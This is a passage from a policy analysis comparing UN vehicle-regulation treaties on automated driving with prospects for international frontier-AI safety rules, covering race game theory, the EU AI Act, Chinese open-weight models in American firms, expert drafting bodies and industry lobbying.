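| **X chooses A** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **X chooses B** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Both states do better with a common standard than without one. If they settle on A, Y would have preferred B, but switching alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1. X is in the same position if they settle on B. Once either standard is in place, neither state gains by leaving it, so nobody has to police the agreement. They still disagree about which standard to choose, since that decides who gets 4 and who gets 2.

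Krasner thought that power usually settles that quarrel. A strong state can decide who takes part in the negotiation, commit first so that others have to follow, or change the payoffs by threatening to withhold something else. The EU committed first on cybersecurity, and China followed with a similar standard. China instead joined the drafting on automated driving, which gave it a chance to bring the common text closer to its own plans. The WP.29 text also made the quarrel milder than it is in the table, because it lets each government keep its own approval system and each manufacturer define its own benchmark driver.

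A race has a different structure. Suppose that X and Y are developing a powerful technology and each can be careful or fast.

| | Y is careful | Y is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **X is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **X is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

X does better by going fast whatever Y does, getting 4 instead of 3 if Y is careful and 2 instead of 1 if Y is fast. The same is true for Y, so both go fast and get 2, although both would get 3 if both were careful. Promising to be careful does not help by itself, because each side gains 1 by breaking the promise. If the other side detects a breach with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*, each side will keep the promise only when *p* × *F* is greater than 1. With an even chance of detection, the penalty must be more than twice the gain from cheating.

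Agreeing on vehicle rules is mostly like choosing a common standard. A government could try to race foreign competitors instead by letting its companies put half-tested cars on the road first. But most of the resulting deaths would be at home, and the cars might not sell abroad.

Frontier AI could resemble either a choice of standard or a race, depending on what governments are deciding. If they want a common format for reporting incidents, or a common method for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, they are choosing a standard. If they are deciding whether to delay a powerful model, they may be in a race, provided they believe that a lead of a few months brings a lasting military or commercial advantage. If they came to think that a lead was worth much less, so that going fast alone yielded 2.5 instead of 4, each side would prefer to be careful as long as it expected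 the other to be careful too. They would then need reliable information about each other more than they would need penalties.

### Harm that crosses borders

Governments have a motive to agree on AI safety that they lack on road safety, because an AI model can do harm in countries that never approved it. Accounting for that harm changes the payoffs of the AI race.

Suppose each side that goes fast causes an expected loss of *h* to both sides. Against a careful rival, going fast now yields 4 − *h*, compared with 3 for being careful. Against a fast rival, it yields 2 − 2*h*, compared with 1 − *h* for being careful. In both cases the gain from going fast is 1 − *h*.

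If *h* is greater than 1, each side is careful for its own sake and no treaty is necessary. If *h* is 0.5, both sides still race, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both were careful. The shared danger doubles each side's gain from an agreement, from 1 to 2, and halves the temptation to break it.

This favours agreement, but two things could prevent it. Nobody can measure *h* in advance, and a government that thinks it is small will keep racing however alarmed the others are. The harm may also fall mainly on other countries. If X's haste hurts only Y, X gains as much from going fast as it did in the original race and has almost no reason to want rules. Y, which has a strong reason to want them, must then offer X something or threaten it to get its agreement.

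### Two yes votes that trade explains poorly

The American vote on the agreement of June 2026 is hard to explain by access to markets, because the GTR gave American companies no right to sell cars anywhere.

Working on the common draft had an indirect benefit for the United States, because its officials could also influence Regulation 185, the GTR's twin. That regulation is due to apply in markets such as Japan and Britain, so an American company that wants to run robotaxis in Tokyo or London will have to meet it. It is also likely to matter commercially, since CTV News reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on it, all in favour.

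Access to markets explains the years of drafting better than it explains the vote. By June the text was settled, and the United States could have abstained, as Tunisia did, without making it any harder for American companies to sell abroad. Voting yes also had almost no downside, so the vote is consistent with a commercial motive but isn't good evidence of one.

Russia's vote is harder to connect with trade. Sanctions have closed much of its car trade with the West, and shared technical rules do not reopen it. China exported 582,700 vehicles to Russia in 2025, more than to any other country except Mexico, according to Shen in *China's auto exports stay No.1 globally as Mexico replaces Russia*. Sharing requirements with its main supplier could save Russia some effort, but it can accept Chinese cars without the UN. The other parties did not need Russia for commercial reasons either, since it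 accounts for 1.7% of the world's new car registrations. François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, left Russia out when he listed the major markets behind the rules in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

A likelier explanation is that Russia had little to gain by objecting. An objection would have blocked the GTR, on which China had worked hard, but left Regulation 185 in place. This is a guess about motives, and it does not explain why Russia voted yes when it could have abstained. On this evidence, the commercial argument explains which governments did the work and which will enforce the result. Governments also had little to lose by voting yes, which better explains why none objected.

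### Where frontier AI has no checkpoint

A large market can get foreign companies to follow its rules only if its government can keep products out until they comply. Imported cars have to arrive by ship or lorry, and in most countries an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can register one. AI models seldom face similar controls. A developer can serve customers in a hundred countries from computers in one of them, without the product passing through customs.

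The United States does not require federal approval before a company releases an AI model. China's rules come closer to type approval. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. But the requirement does not cover what Chinese developers release abroad.

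The EU has gone furthest in regulating the models themselves. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if the provider releases the weights under a free and open licence, unless the model counts as a *systemic risk*.

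The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models exceed. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine the model, and require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

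Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model judges its own compliance, and the regulator checks after release. This is closer to American car law than to European car law, which requires a certificate before sale. A regulator that acts after release may be too late to prevent harm, but the prospect of a large fine or of losing European customers can still give the developer a commercial reason to comply. That reason is weaker for developers with little European revenue to lose, which may include those that give their models away.

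### Chinese models inside American companies

American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models shows how little borders can matter. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House of Representatives committees published a joint investigation, which found the models in wide use across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs looked most closely at Airbnb, the delivery service DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. In April the House Homeland Security Committee had written to Airbnb's chief executive, quoting his explanation that Alibaba's Qwen model was "fast and cheap".

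The chairs advocate a harder line on China, as the title of their press release shows (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026), but their account of how the models spread does not depend on their politics. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies then buy. The final customer may not know where the model came from. The chairs compare this with the equipment of the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove from American telephone networks. That equipment was easier for inspectors to find than a renamed model inside another company's product, because it was physically installed on masts.

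Regulation 155 gave the EU bargaining power because carmakers that did not comply lost European sales, as Porsche did. Washington lacks much of that power over Chinese developers whose models can be downloaded. An American company that runs such a model on its own computers may pay the developer nothing, so the developer loses little if Washington forbids the practice, and the threat of a ban gives it little reason to test its next model more carefully. This may be changing. The chairs report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Paid licences would give Chinese developers foreign revenue to protect. Access restrictions would give the Chinese government its own means of control, although copies already downloaded would remain in circulation.

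The same investigation describes harm in a country that had no part in releasing the model. Over several days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the chairs cite, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool that was developed in China and ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

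Newer models could make such attacks more damaging. The chairs cite an American developer's finding that the latest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as the American model Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model in this field so far. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

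Such attacks are more likely to push China towards common rules if China suffers from them too. The South Korean breaches did not directly harm China, and a country has little reason to hold back when the harm it causes falls elsewhere. But criminals can download the same model and use it against Chinese banks, and an American open-weight model of similar ability would expose both countries. The more widely attackers use these models, the more the harm is shared.

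So far, the chairs have mostly proposed building up American open-weight models, finding out where Chinese ones are running, and keeping the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Federal purchasing could work as a checkpoint, since a supplier that wants government contracts has to show which models it uses, but it would cover only part of the economy. A rule that excludes models by country of origin also gives a Chinese developer no way to qualify by making its model safer.

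### Could an EU rule for AI spread worldwide?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because of the size of its market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the draft AI Act and expected parts of it to spread in two ways. In the *de facto* form, companies offer the EU-compliant product elsewhere because one version is cheaper than two. In the *de jure* form, other governments copy the law. They thought the de facto form was more likely when the EU has a large market, stricter rules than other jurisdictions and competent regulators, when customers keep buying despite a modest rise in price or fall in quality, and when separate versions are expensive.

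The Porsche Macan differs from the cars that replaced it on the last condition. Porsche could keep selling the old version in other markets at little extra cost. But a company planning a new car has to choose its electronics early, and two designs would mean running two development programmes.

The strongest argument that the EU's AI rules would have a worldwide effect is that several of them apply to the whole model or the whole company. A developer is unlikely to pay for a second training run just for Europe. To protect a model from theft, it has to secure every copy, including those in California. If it tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the Commission, the results also apply to the same model sold in Brazil. Frontier developers also replace their models much faster than carmakers do, so a new rule would soon cover most of what they sell. Few old designs would remain on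 sale, like those that Regulation 155 removed.

Other governments might also copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely to do so than the United States, because it had often drawn on EU laws before. China's later standard on vehicle cybersecurity fits that pattern, although it drew on a UN text that the EU shared with others.

However, developers can limit many of the changes that users notice to one region. They can filter answers, switch off a feature or delay a launch according to where the customer is, which costs far less than fitting new electronics to a car. They can also withhold a product from a region. In 2024, Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which process images as well as text, did not grant people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its complaint mainly concerned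 data protection, but any developer that finds the AI Act too costly has the same option. Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction also needs some caution, because they wrote before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models and were most confident about specific uses such as medical devices.

Even where the rule spreads, it may not change much. A company that already tests its models and guards them against theft can meet much of the Act by documenting what it does. To change how the leading developers behave, the Commission would have to require more than they already do, and they would have to think the European market worth the expense.

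The EU's requirements for testing, security and incident reporting will probably influence companies that run their own models and have many European customers, but will have much less influence on developers of free open-weight models with few sales in Europe. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a company that keeps its most capable model for its own research does not place it on the EU market. The threat of losing European customers does not apply to these models, which are the ones most likely to worry a rival government.

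## Drafting by engineers and the technical framing

Governments that want a common rule still have to agree on its wording. For automated driving, they gave the drafting to engineers and vehicle regulators, who met every three weeks on average for two years.

### How the group worked

The informal working group on ADS had six co-chairs, one each from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its four secretaries came from outside government. Two represented carmakers (the American Automotive Policy Council and the international association OICA), one came from JASIC, a Japanese centre for vehicle standards, and one came from SAE International, an engineering society that publishes technical standards. In the two years before the vote, the group held eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

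The informal group built on the work of two earlier groups, which had worked on what an automated vehicle must be able to do and how to check that it can. WP.29 took up their guidelines in March 2022, as GlobalAutoRegs records. GRVA then divided the remaining work between the informal group, which wrote the technical requirements, and a series of workshops, which worked on the administrative provisions and the guidance. Two "ambassadors", one of them Dutch, kept each side informed about the other's work. By May 2026, after meetings in Shanghai and Bangkok, the workshops had nothing left to discuss about the administrative provisions, according to UNECE's *GRVA workshops on ADS status report*.

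Putting unsettled text in square brackets also helped, because it let drafts move up through the committees with some disagreements unresolved. But this method crowds work into the last months. In May 2026, five weeks before the vote, GRVA's experts noticed that the group had left out material it had already agreed in a working paper, and had to write revisions.

Most of the delegates regulate vehicles for a living. NHTSA leads the American delegation, and China's industry ministry announced that country's part in the work. Ministers approve the EU's votes, but the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) presents the June proposals to them as a table of regulation numbers, agenda titles and document references. The first entry is an amendment on electromagnetic compatibility. The table has no column for who proposed a text or which other governments support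 it.

The session reports on the ADS text, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, show delegates disagreeing about definitions, missing paragraphs and the timetable. They record no discussion of whether a foreign car might send data to its country of origin, which countries' cars a government should admit, or the war in Ukraine. Official summaries leave things out, and delegates may well have discussed all three outside the sessions, but their absence from the reports suggests that delegates didn't consider them part of the forum's work.

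### Two theories of technical cooperation

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), David Mitrany made the classic argument for keeping practical tasks apart from political quarrels. Many of his contemporaries hoped for a world federation after the war, but Mitrany thought states would never agree on a constitution for one. He proposed a separate organisation for each practical task, such as railways, shipping or aviation, with only the members and powers that the task needed. A government could then give up a little control over shipping without a debate about sovereignty. He also expected the habit of working together to spread until war between the participants made little sense, but the case for separating practical tasks from politics does not depend on that prediction.

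Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) describes the people who make such cooperation work. An *epistemic community* is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to advance. Officials facing a problem they do not understand ask their experts. If the experts in rival countries belong to the same community, the governments receive similar advice and their positions move closer together. Haas had earlier studied the plan to clean up the Mediterranean, which included coastal states on very bad terms with each other. He found that governments did the most where marine scientists and their allies had gained influence inside the ministries.

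Vehicle engineers fit this description fairly well. They want fewer crashes, they analyse hazards in similar ways, they accept simulation and track tests as evidence, and those who come to Geneva generally favour common rules.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli are much more doubtful that experts are just looking for the best answer. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011) they studied the private bodies that write international accounting rules and product standards. They argued that technical knowledge can rule out bad solutions, but it usually doesn't settle the quarrel Krasner described over which workable one to choose, and somebody has to pay to change. The winners tend to be those who hear about a proposal early and present a united position. They surveyed companies and found that European firms did better than American ones in international product standards. Each European country has one national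 standards body that feeds into the international level, whereas American firms deal with many competing organisations.

WP.29 is a body of governments, so the argument needs some adjustment. If it still holds there, we should expect states to compete to draft the rules, and to fight hardest over details that match or contradict what they already do at home.

### China moves to the front of the room

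China's behaviour fits Büthe and Mattli's argument. *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars* (Wu, 2026) reports that the day after the vote, China's industry ministry listed the country's posts as vice-chair of GRVA and co-chair of the earlier group on functional requirements to support the claim that China had led the core drafting. Cui Dongshu, who heads the secretariat of the China Passenger Car Association, told Wu that China used to carry out standards set by Europe and the United States and now helps to write them.

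The ministry names the technical background, guiding principles and technical rationale as the core sections. In a GTR, such material belongs mainly in the opening statement that explains the rule, and the requirements follow in a separate part. The ministry says China's proposals also covered driving tasks, the user interface and testing, so China may have shaped the requirements too, but nobody has published a count of whose proposals made it into the final text. Five other co-chairs were working on the same text, and at the final session the American delegate thanked GRVA's chair and the American carmakers' council for their leadership.

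Cui also argues, in a point closer to Haas, that a standard written without China would be hard to apply there and would lose much of its relevance. More than 60% of new cars sold in China have driving assistance, so a text that ignored Chinese roads would have left out much experience. Influence and expertise are hard to separate here, because the country with the most to gain from shaping the rule may also have the data that the other engineers need.

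### A quarrel over hands-free driving

The longest technical dispute on the record concerns Regulation 171, the rule on driver assistance. In December 2020 the European Commission and Russia jointly proposed the task force that later drafted it (GlobalAutoRegs). The presentation *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)* (Bocharov and Van Impe, 2024) lists what manufacturers wanted from the regulation: use on more kinds of road, stronger control by the system, manoeuvres started by the system, and hands-off driving.

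Bocharov, the Russian chair, and Van Impe, the secretary, also described why these requests are contentious. Drivers have to keep correcting a poor assistance system, but they stop watching a very good one and may not react when it fails. Improving the system can therefore increase the risk that the driver won't react, and engineers have no formula for deciding when to stop improving it.

The task force dealt with part of the difficulty through its choice of verbs. It used "shall" for what the system must do in every relevant test, "shall aim to" where circumstances may prevent success, and "shall be designed to" where an assessor can judge the design more easily than the performance. These distinctions are sensible engineering, since no car can guarantee a result in all traffic. They also let negotiators weaken a duty without deleting it, a change a minister would be unlikely to notice.

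The first version of the regulation covered hands-on systems, and manufacturers' remaining requests returned in later amendments. By October 2024 the task force was discussing whether to allow system-initiated manoeuvres beyond highways, according to UNECE's *Agenda for the 35th ADAS task force session* (2024). In January 2026 China's delegate asked GRVA why the regulation kept changing and whether there was evidence that earlier versions were safe enough. China has no vote on Regulation 171 but was writing its own standard and following the work closely. Norway raised a similar question and worried that the newest version would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The Russian chair replied that each set of amendments added new uses rather than correcting safety defects, according to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). GRVA adopted the draft at the same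 session.

In May the argument moved to a new category, the "highway-like road". China's expert said the category was incompatible with China's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what it would do for safety. The task force has since paused its work until it receives concrete proposals.

Much of this fits Büthe and Mattli's account. The definition of a road determines where a carmaker may sell a feature, and China objected to one that did not match its own system. But the two sides do not look like geopolitical blocs. China and Norway were the sceptics, while a Russian official defended amendments that gave Western manufacturers much of what they had asked for. The technical setting changed who was on the same side but did not remove conflicts of interest.

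### Russia keeps its chair

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely tested Mitrany's first claim. Before the invasion, a Russian expert co-chaired the driver-assistance task force. In January he complained to GRVA that attendance had fallen from about 80 experts to 50 and asked for more engagement (UNECE, *ADAS*, 2022). In May, a Russian co-chair was still reporting to GRVA on the task force's progress (UNECE, *Status report of the ADAS task force*, 2022).

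In April 2023 UNECE, the parent of WP.29, voted by 40 to 2, with five abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression against Ukraine and demand that Russia withdraw its forces. In the resolution, printed in its *Biennial Report* (2023), UNECE also asked the secretariat to help Ukraine and to avoid recognising any change of borders. The resolution does not address Russia's place in technical bodies. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2023), a month later the Russian co-chair presented the coming draft of Regulation 171, and experts from Germany, Japan and Canada commented on test methods and driver education.

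Russian and Western experts kept working together on the rules after the US and Britain sanctioned Bocharov's employer in 2024. The US Treasury blacklisted the employer, a Russian state institute for automotive research called NAMI, on 23 February (OFAC, 2024). Seventeen days later, Bocharov presented the draft regulation at a symposium alongside Van Impe, who represented the electric-vehicle association AVERE and gave a Tesla email address. Britain sanctioned NAMI in June, calling it a business affiliated with the Russian government (UK government, 2024). A Russian delegate still chaired the task force in January 2026, and in May GRVA's experts worked through British amendments to the task force's texts.

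A technical subject does not guarantee this kind of protection. The Danube Commission, which deals with navigation on the river, suspended Russia from all its meetings on 17 March 2022, according to its *Working group on technical matters (11-13 October 2022)* (2022). Russia had also led the negotiations on road safety resolutions at the UN General Assembly since 2009. ITS International's *Russia cannot lead UN road safety* (2022) reports that a European safety group called that position untenable in 2022. Ukraine lies on the Danube and belongs to the commission, and the General Assembly is very public. By contrast, a task force on lane changes has little connection to the fighting and is almost unknown to voters, which may have mattered as much as its technical character.

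The war did affect the vehicle treaties, though, where they require authorities to deal with one another. WP.29's November 2023 agenda had an item called "Russian Federation issues" (UNECE's *Russian Federation issues* (2023)). UNECE's *Regarding the creation of obstacles in the implementation of provisions* (2023) summarises Russia's allegations. Russia complained that foreign authorities were avoiding inspections of Russian factories, which meant Russian manufacturers could lose their approvals, and were not answering when Russia asked whether a certificate was genuine. It threatened to disregard any approval that the issuing authority did not confirm within 30 days. It also objected that European carmakers had stopped supplying parts and had cut Russian dealers off from their service systems.

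The Dutch delegate answered by pointing to arrangements from the Covid-19 pandemic, as if the obstacle were only a practical problem of travel. Russia said it would accept any approval uploaded to DETA, a shared database that Germany hosts, without further confirmation. Officials can use the database to check a certificate without writing to a hostile counterpart, but they cannot use it to inspect a factory.

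This evidence supports Mitrany's modest claim but not his larger hope. Officials from countries on opposite sides of a war went on drafting together, but more than sixty years of common vehicle rules in Europe did nothing visible to prevent the invasion. Mutual recognition began to fail afterwards because it needed more goodwill than drafting did. Russia's involvement also looks limited outside the areas it led. Its delegation's instructions for the November 2025 session, in ТК056's *Формирование позиции делегации РФ на 197-ю сессию Всемирного форума* (2025), were to "take note" of item after item, including the progress on automated driving.

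### WP.29's own trouble with AI

Vehicle regulators have been trying to write about AI since December 2020, and progress has been slow even though they know one another well. By November 2023 GRVA had a draft resolution containing definitions and principles, but delegates could not agree on its status. OICA and SAE International wanted a formal resolution so that more people would notice it, while Canada thought it needed more discussion. In January 2024 GRVA downgraded the text to a "guidance document", and in March Canada and the European Commission said it did not need endorsement yet. WP.29 adopted it that June under a still more modest title, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024).

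Britain and Germany proposed a dedicated group in March 2025. Manufacturers were already submitting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies had developed it. The group was to review existing standards and research, write best-practice guidance, report back, and then consider further steps. China, the EU and the United States supported the proposal. The EU added that the result must not prevent governments from writing binding requirements later, and the United States wanted the leadership to reflect WP.29's worldwide membership, according to UNECE's *AI* (2025).

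A year was too short for the group's first plan, and in March 2026 it asked for new terms of reference. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new terms would have the group first define the AI systems it was discussing and then produce a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers. The European Commission wondered whether the group simply needed more time. Britain, Canada, France, Sweden and the United States backed the change because the first plan had been so ambitious. Sweden warned that somebody would still have to explain how authorities should assess AI.

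The drafting was difficult. One version of the risk catalogue lists 23 risks, while the carmakers' and suppliers' associations identified 14, according to documents on GlobalAutoRegs. In June 2026 the experts limited the examples to driving functions and deleted a section on other uses (UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The document was still unfinished when WP.29 met that month (UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, 2026). WP.29 extended the mandate to June 2027, and in July the chairs offered to help fix "structural shortcomings" in the draft, including its failure to separate core concepts from ways of implementing them (UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

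Rivalry between great powers does not explain the delay. Britain, Japan and the United States hold the co-chair posts, and China has none (UNECE's *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026)). Yet five of the six documents listed as the basis for the May draft are papers that China had submitted for the literature review, judging by the reference numbers in UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The main open disagreement, over the terms of reference, was between the European Commission and several of its closest partners, two of them EU members.

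A likelier cause is the difference in subject matter. The ADS group regulated one task, driving, and could mostly ignore which technology performed it. The AI group has to describe a technology that is used for many tasks, and it made progress by shortening the list of tasks. A committee on frontier AI would start with a much longer list and could not shorten it the same way, because the models are designed to be general-purpose.

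### Standards bodies and AI institutes

Outside WP.29, two settings come closest to engineers drafting AI rules across borders.

| | ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Members | national standards bodies | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| China | full voting member | not a member |
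| Main output | voluntary standards on terms, risk management and company processes | one guide to automated tests, July 2026 |
| Limits on what a model may be able to do | none in those standards | none |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017. It held its first plenary meeting in Beijing the following year, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work: assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation complies. The standard closely resembles a carmaker's safety management system, but the vehicle rules also require a safety case for the particular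 product, which an official may reject. A company whose procedures were in order could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a dangerous model through bad judgment.

The vocabulary carries over to AI. The WP.29 group has ISO/IEC 42001 and several related standards on its reading list, and the intergovernmental International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) takes its definitions of explainability and robustness from ISO/IEC texts. Rival states can evidently agree on definitions. However, Büthe and Mattli studied ISO and the IEC, and their warning is just as relevant to the two organisations' work on AI.

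The AI safety institutes work closer to frontier AI, since several of them test advanced models. They formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member, which is part of the standards agency NIST, has promised to promote good measurement science in the discussions and also to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026). The second aim conflicts with Mitrany's idea of keeping technical cooperation separate from national politics.

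By early 2026 the members had agreed on eight points, including that evaluators should state beforehand what they are testing for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Five questions remained open, including what evaluators should keep secret and whether a test needs a *risk model*, meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

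The network finished its first guidance document around the time of a July meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It gives detailed advice on choosing a test, checking the automatic grader against human judgment, and finding out whether a model saw the questions in training. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents that carry out long tasks, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. It also gives no advice on interpreting results. These omissions include most of what would worry a rival government. The members plan to cover agents next.

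China is meanwhile building its own benchmark. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led project on risks that include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The two efforts may prove compatible, but no joint group with Chinese and American co-chairs is drafting them.

### What AI experts would have to agree on

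Engineers could write the ADS text because their governments already agreed, without much discussion, on what counted as a failure. China and the United States, for example, both consider it a failure when a car runs someone over. Governments agree less about what counts as a failure in AI. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so an answer that an American evaluator regards as accurate could be a safety failure in China, and measurement cannot settle that disagreement. A common list of hazards would have to leave political speech to each government, as the vehicle rules do with certification, and start with harms that all of them fear, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

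Agreeing on how to measure those hazards is hard. Two laboratories that run the same braking test on the same car should get nearly the same distance, but two institutes that test the same AI model can report very different results. Suppose a model has an independent 20% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt reports 20%. One that allows ten and counts any success reports about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Better prompts or tools could raise both figures. NAAIMES therefore wants the grading to stay the same across models but lets evaluators vary the prompts when they are looking for a model's best performance. That is reasonable for science, but a treaty would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the score that triggers action.

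Secrecy makes this worse. Anyone may read the UN's braking test, and a manufacturer that prepares for it ends up with better brakes. A developer that trains a model on published test questions may get a better score without a safer model, so NAAIMES suggests keeping questions private. UK AISI's July account notes that Canada's institute would also withhold sensitive material on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, because publishing it could help attackers. Rivals would then have to trust tests that they cannot fully inspect. The results are sensitive too. Unlike a braking distance, which reveals nothing of military value, a high score on an attack test shows a rival what the other side can do.

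Ordinary technical work can resolve some of this. Institutes could exchange harmless practice tests, compare their scores on the same open-weight model and investigate any differences. China and the United States could do that without revealing anything about their best systems. It would show whether their evaluators can reproduce one another's results. Each government would need to know that before relying on a shared threshold.

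The evaluators would also need something like a common profession. Vehicle regulators have career officials and testing laboratories, and they have been meeting for decades. Even so, ITF found that the skills needed to assess AI in vehicles are concentrated in private companies and that public authorities will struggle to build their own. Frontier AI institutes are only a few years old. Their staff at best partly meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They share many standards of evidence, but members of the network have not settled whether their tests need a theory of harm.

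Rival states may be able to agree on safety rules before a profession of regulators exists. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces how American strategists and scientists developed the idea of nuclear arms control in the 1950s and 1960s, and how it reached Soviet officials, partly through scientific meetings, before the two governments limited missile defences in 1972. Those experts dealt with weapons far more sensitive than a car, but they had long and repeated contact with the other side. For AI, Chinese and American experts have regular contact in ISO/IEC and in WP.29's group, but neither body has produced an agreed test for dangerous abilities in frontier models, and the network working on methods for such tests does not include China.

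## Pressure from carmakers, suppliers and AI companies

Carmakers and suppliers helped write the automated driving rules long before they asked governments to vote for them. Their associations supplied secretaries to the drafting group. A secretary usually prepares the agenda, records what the group decided and keeps the current draft. Delegates can correct the text at the next meeting, but the secretary who summarizes their discussion has some influence over the wording. The associations also submit research and proposals early in the drafting, as Sidley notes, when the text is still easy to change.

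### The associations in Geneva

The international carmakers' association, OICA, is made up of national associations, so it represents both companies that need type approval and companies that certify their own cars. After the June vote, its representative reaffirmed OICA's "neutral support" for the UN Regulation and the GTR, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. OICA accepts a government's use of either treaty, but it wants their technical content to match because differences would bring back the duplicate work that common rules are meant to avoid.

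The American Automotive Policy Council (AAPC) has only three members, Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. The United States has no vote on Regulation 185, but through AAPC's post as a secretary, these companies helped draft the technical requirements that the regulation shares with the GTR.

CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, credits its experts with helping to make the rules "technology-neutral and feature-agnostic" (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026). Suppliers have a commercial reason to want this. If the rules required laser sensors, for example, the companies that make them would prosper and those that make only cameras would lose orders. An association with both kinds of member can most easily agree on rules that specify neither technology.

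SAE International, many of whose engineers work for the industry, influenced the rules partly through its definitions of automated driving, which much of the world already used when drafting began.

### What American companies told the regulator

GRVA had already approved the draft GTR when companies answered NHTSA's request for comments in February 2026. Their replies came too late to reshape the text but could still influence the American vote.

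The main industry filing came from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States and include some developers of driverless vehicles. MEMA (2026) wrote for parts suppliers and the Consumer Technology Association (2026) for technology companies. NHTSA also heard from AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who register vehicles and license drivers, and from Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group.

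| | American vote for the GTR | Checks on a manufacturer's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | in favour | no government review before deployment; reviewers inside the company should count as independent |
| MEMA | in favour | keep self-certification; no separate duty on suppliers |
| Consumer Technology Association | no stated position | must fit existing US law |
| AAMVA | supports the draft | approval in advance, third-party review and public summaries |
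| Consumer Reports | no stated position | independent assessment |

The Alliance and MEMA both liked the mix of simulation, track tests and road tests, and the freedom to choose a technology. MEMA worried most about liability within the supply chain. A radar maker does not decide where the finished car will drive, so MEMA wanted only the vehicle's manufacturer to be responsible for the whole system.

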